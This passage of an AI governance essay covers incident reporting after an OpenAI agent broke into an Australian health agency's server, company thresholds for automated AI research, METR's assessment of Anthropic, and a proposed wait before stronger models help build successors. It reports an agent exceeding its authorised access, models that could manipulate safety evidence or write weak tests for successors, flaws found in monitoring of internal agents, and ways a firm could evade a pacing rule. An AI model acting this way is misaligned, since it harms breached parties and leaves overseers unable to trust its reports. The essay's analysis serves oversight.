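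Some of the delay happened within the government. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator knew. Companies need a better place to send such reports, and the people who read them need to know whom to tell.

According to Smalley and Greig, OpenAI judged that the failed attempt on the health institute's data didn't meet the company's own criterion for disclosure because it "seemed consistent with public access". But the attempt came just before the successful break-in and looks more like a near miss in aviation. Companies that write their own criteria will tend to leave such cases out, even in good faith.

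The American laws would probably not have helped. Nobody died or was injured, so the breach seems to fall outside California's definition, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. More importantly, reports under both laws go to the state's own officials, and reports under the AI Act go to European officials. None of the three laws was written to make a developer warn a foreign agency when the developer's agent breaks into the agency's server. That is a serious omission when an agent can reach any website in the world.

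We can learn little about self-adaptation from this case, because the reports don't suggest that the agent had changed itself. The many-hands problem didn't arise either, because OpenAI both built and ran the agent. Notification failed even in this simple case. If the provider, deployer and model developer had been separate, each could reasonably have assumed that another would give notice.

### Which rules bind anyone

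Australia had no law that required OpenAI to report the breach. Each company decided for itself whether to report, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which covered a parliamentary hearing in October. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing that the company supported a legal duty to report, so that it would no longer have to decide alone.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes one of them, which is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. Depending on the final wording, that could cover near misses. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government also plans a regulator that could penalise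 companies for failing to notify it quickly. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027, so none of this is binding yet.

The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. This suits learned behaviour because a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm or knew what the agent would do. But liability would depend on what courts considered reasonable, and the offence as described applies to the developer. If the hospital group had caused the harm by connecting an agent to the wrong system, the offence might not cover the party most at fault.

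The most detailed government guidance specifically about agents is Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority released in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks beforehand and limit its tools and permissions to match, and to make named people accountable, with checkpoints where they must approve important actions. Organisations should also test agents before use, monitor them afterwards, and train the people who work with them. The framework recommends dividing responsibilities explicitly among developers, tool providers and users, a practical answer to the many-hands problem. The hospital group could use it almost as a checklist. It is voluntary, although a court might one day treat it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done.

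On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework could require companies to warn victims abroad, which no single country can easily arrange. But the Secretary-General can't make states agree, and two days earlier the weapons talks in Geneva had ended without even a mandate to negotiate.

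For the purchasing agent, then, the contract has to set most of the reporting duties. The hospital group could require the provider to report within 72 hours any harmful or unauthorised behaviour by the same agent at any customer, even if nobody was hurt and the cause is still unknown. The group should give the provider a telephone number that somebody answers at night, and promise to report its own incidents on the same terms. The provider is the only party that hears from every customer, so it may be able to connect an allergic reaction in one city with a strange order in another.

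## Governing AI that helps to build its successors

The purchasing agent can also change for reasons outside the hospital group's contract. Its provider builds it on a general-purpose model from an AI company, and AI companies increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. When a new model replaces the old one, the agent may order differently even though nobody has changed its notes or routines.

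In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and trains its own successor, which then does the same. Ren and colleagues trace the idea to I. J. Good, who suggested in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion".

### A loop that runs through a company

When the purchasing agent rewrites a routine, a running system changes. When a company trains a successor, the old model stays as it was and a new one appears beside it. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one step of improvement as

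$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

where $X$ is the thing that changes, $\Phi$ is feedback and $I$ is the "improver", meaning whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes. At an AI company, $I$ includes the staff, their computers and the current models. Improvement becomes recursive only if $I$ gets better too, and a better agent isn't necessarily a better improver. An agent could order gloves perfectly and be useless at designing another purchasing agent, so ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how far the loop has closed.

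In some ways this loop is easier to govern than the agent's daily changes. It takes weeks or months, it needs a lot of computing power, and the provider can go back to the old model if the new one turns out badly. But the old model may have written the training code, chosen the data and graded the tests. If the provider has its current agent write the tests for the next one, and the current agent treats split orders as normal, it probably won't write a test for them. Its successor can then inherit the habit and still pass.

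Product rules mostly apply too late to cover the use of AI to build its successors. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, so a company can probably use an unreleased model in its own research for months without the Act's main duties applying. California is a partial exception, because it requires the largest developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

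### From writing code to choosing research directions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from chatbots that supplied snippets of code, to agents that edit and run code, to a possible future in which models build and train their successors. The figures below come from that essay and cover the first half of 2026.

| What AI does | What people still do | Evidence from Anthropic |
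|---|---|---|
| Writes code | Set the task and review the result | Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 80% of the code merged in May |
| Runs experiments towards a fixed goal | Choose the goal and the measure of success | Claude made a small training program about 52 times faster; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster |
| Designs the experiments | Choose the problem and the scoring | On one safety problem, agents closed 97% of a performance gap; two researchers closed 23% in a week |
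| Chooses the next step in an investigation | Choose the investigation | Claude's choice beat the researcher's in 64% of 129 cases |
| Chooses research directions and builds a successor | Oversee and verify, at most | Not yet |

The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher was about to make a poor choice. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, models did better only about 20% of the time.

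*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers by what improves and who checks the improvement. In nearly all of them, a person audits the results of an automatic check. In the rest, a person either reviews every change or plays no part. Improvement works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and the check is weakest when a model assesses itself.

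In their account, choosing a research direction is hard to automate for two reasons. Someone has to verify whether a direction succeeded, and better checking tools can help with that. But someone also has to decide what deserves checking, and no checking tool does this. The problem had already appeared by the early 1980s. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, a program from that time that rewrote its own problem-solving strategies, depended heavily on its user to discard the bad ones.

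People's hold on direction also limits the speed of the whole process. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor $s$, the whole goes faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If people keep 10% of the work, the total speed-up can't be more than tenfold even if AI does the rest instantly, though that is still a lot. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if its models never learned to choose good research directions, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. I find this fairly convincing as an argument about speed, but it doesn't show that the people choosing directions would still understand what they were directing.

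The last stage is the hardest for a regulator because AI systems would then supply much of the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a company would have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The largest developers have each published a safety framework with a threshold for automated AI research. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025).

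| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Models could replace all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a mid-career engineer. "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |
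| What follows | Security projects, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments and reports with outside review | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a separate trust | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |

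A company whose progress had doubled could cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well short of OpenAI's fivefold one. Each of the three companies decides whether it has crossed its own threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is based on how the current pace of progress compares with the past pace. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but a company can come to depend heavily on its models without reaching it.

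Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped an earlier pledge to pause, partly because one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's commitment at this threshold, whatever its rivals do, is now to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it holds a significant lead, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can argue convincingly that they have contained catastrophic risk. Such evidence will often be hard to get because companies keep their best models private.

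### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks at the company, METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

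The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the estimates.

| Basis | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
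| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It also found that AI working alone couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

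Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Cotra (2026), who works for METR but had no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Those reasons matter because a doubling counts towards Anthropic's threshold only if AI is a plausible cause.

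An earlier episode shows why outside access was still worth having. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version that it was plausible the company had exceeded that factor, and the evaluator METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

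On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. Its reasons were its general pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not anything it had observed in existing ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Acting on an expectation is sensible here because by the time a doubling is certain, the faster process has been running for months.

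### What a doubling implies

Anthropic's policy defines doubled progress as two years' worth in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain, and doubled progress means 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of

$$\frac{81}{3} = 27 = 3^3$$

which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one.

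Cotra adds that researchers also need computing power for experiments, so their labour is only one input to better algorithms. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or ninefold in the example above. Cotra estimates about tenfold, after allowing for good ideas getting harder to find.

The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If overall progress is $r$ times as fast, with the other assumptions unchanged, the required speed-up in labour is $(2r-1)^2$. That gives about 2.6 for $r = 1.3$ and 25 for $r = 3$. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions.

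### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited one model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

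In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Kavukcuoglu may have used the term more loosely than the October report, or the situation may have changed. But both statements could also be true as they stand. If other sources of progress were slowing, AI could contribute a large share of the gains while the overall trend stayed straight. A regulator that looked only for acceleration would miss this, so it should also ask how fast a company would progress without using its newest models.

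### Evaluators inside companies

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and likened them to the examiners who work inside large banks. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

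Such access can expose faults that outsiders would miss. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates how independent outside assessors are. A bank examiner works for the state and has a legal right to see the books, whereas an AI company can withdraw an assessor's invitation. During METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. It also discloses that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's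 work.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. This right is valuable because readers at least know which conclusions they must take on trust. But trade secrets, though a legitimate reason to withhold evidence from competitors, are a poor reason to withhold it from a government. Bank examiners' detailed findings are usually confidential too, but a regulator reads them and can act on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should demand the full METR report. It would be better to have a permanent authority that could read unredacted findings and had staff able to understand them.

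### Proposals to slow the loop

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing and proposed that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Taken literally, this rule would allow nearly everything companies do today, because people still approve the training runs. The rule would be stronger if it specified what the approver must know. Someone who approves a training run without understanding the code or the tests is in much the same position as the manager who signs 500 orders a week.

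Later proposals focus on speed. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The tools would make it possible to slow down without committing anyone to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

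David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules that will keep out competitors. It is somewhat persuasive against compulsory assessments and testing, because their fixed costs are harder for small companies to bear, though lawmakers could exempt companies far from the frontier. It is less persuasive against the wait, which most disadvantages the company with the strongest model.

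Some also doubt the premise. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who says the big companies are jumping on a "hype train". METR's findings make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as marketing, but Anthropic's commercial interests remain relevant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as saying that it would lose to rivals if it failed to close the loop, and that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company in that position has reason to support a rule that binds everyone, but also to want that rule to be weak.

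### How anyone could verify a wait

A 90-day wait would delay the next model by less than 90 days, because the company could keep working with its older model. Suppose, with invented figures, that building the next model takes $T_{old} = 180$ days with the older model's help and $T_{new} = 120$ days with the newer one's. A wait of $w$ days adds

$$w\left(1 - \frac{T_{new}}{T_{old}}\right) = 90 \times \left(1 - \frac{120}{180}\right) = 30 \text{ days}$$

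If the newer model could do the job in 30 days, the same wait would add 75 days. The rule therefore causes little delay when a new model barely speeds up research and much more when the speedup is drastic, which is desirable. The 90 days also give people time to test the model before it influences its successor.

Checking that a company is waiting is harder than checking that it has paused all training. A pause leaves computers idle, which an inspector might notice from their electricity use. A company that is waiting can run the same computers at full power with the older model, so the inspector has to know what the company uses each model for.

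Logs could show this. Anthropic's policy already includes the goal of keeping comprehensive records of all critical AI development. An embedded evaluator could compare the log of research sessions with the list of models allowed to take part. If one session in 1,000 broke the rule, a random sample of 3,000 would include at least one violation with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

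This works only if the log is complete. So the evaluator would need to compare it with independent records of computer use, since a company could run the forbidden sessions on machines the log doesn't cover.

The company could also get around the rule without breaking its wording. It could have the new model write thousands of solved problems, train the older model on them, and use the older model for the research. Or it could introduce five slightly stronger models in place of one much stronger one, just as the purchasing agent splits a large order into small ones. The rule should therefore cover the new model's outputs as well as the model itself, and compare each new model's strength with that of the last model that completed a wait.

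An evaluator could publish the result without revealing much, since saying that a certain model did no research work between two dates discloses far less than the evidence METR had to leave out. A wait is therefore easier to verify in public than a claim about how fast a company is progressing.

Verification between countries is much harder. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continues while others stop could take the lead. A credible agreement also has to specify what triggers a slowdown, what ends it and who settles disputes. Evaluators inside American companies can't check a laboratory that refuses to admit them. But a national rule could give each company time to test its own models, and it would let governments find out whether the logs and inspections work before an international agreement depends on them.
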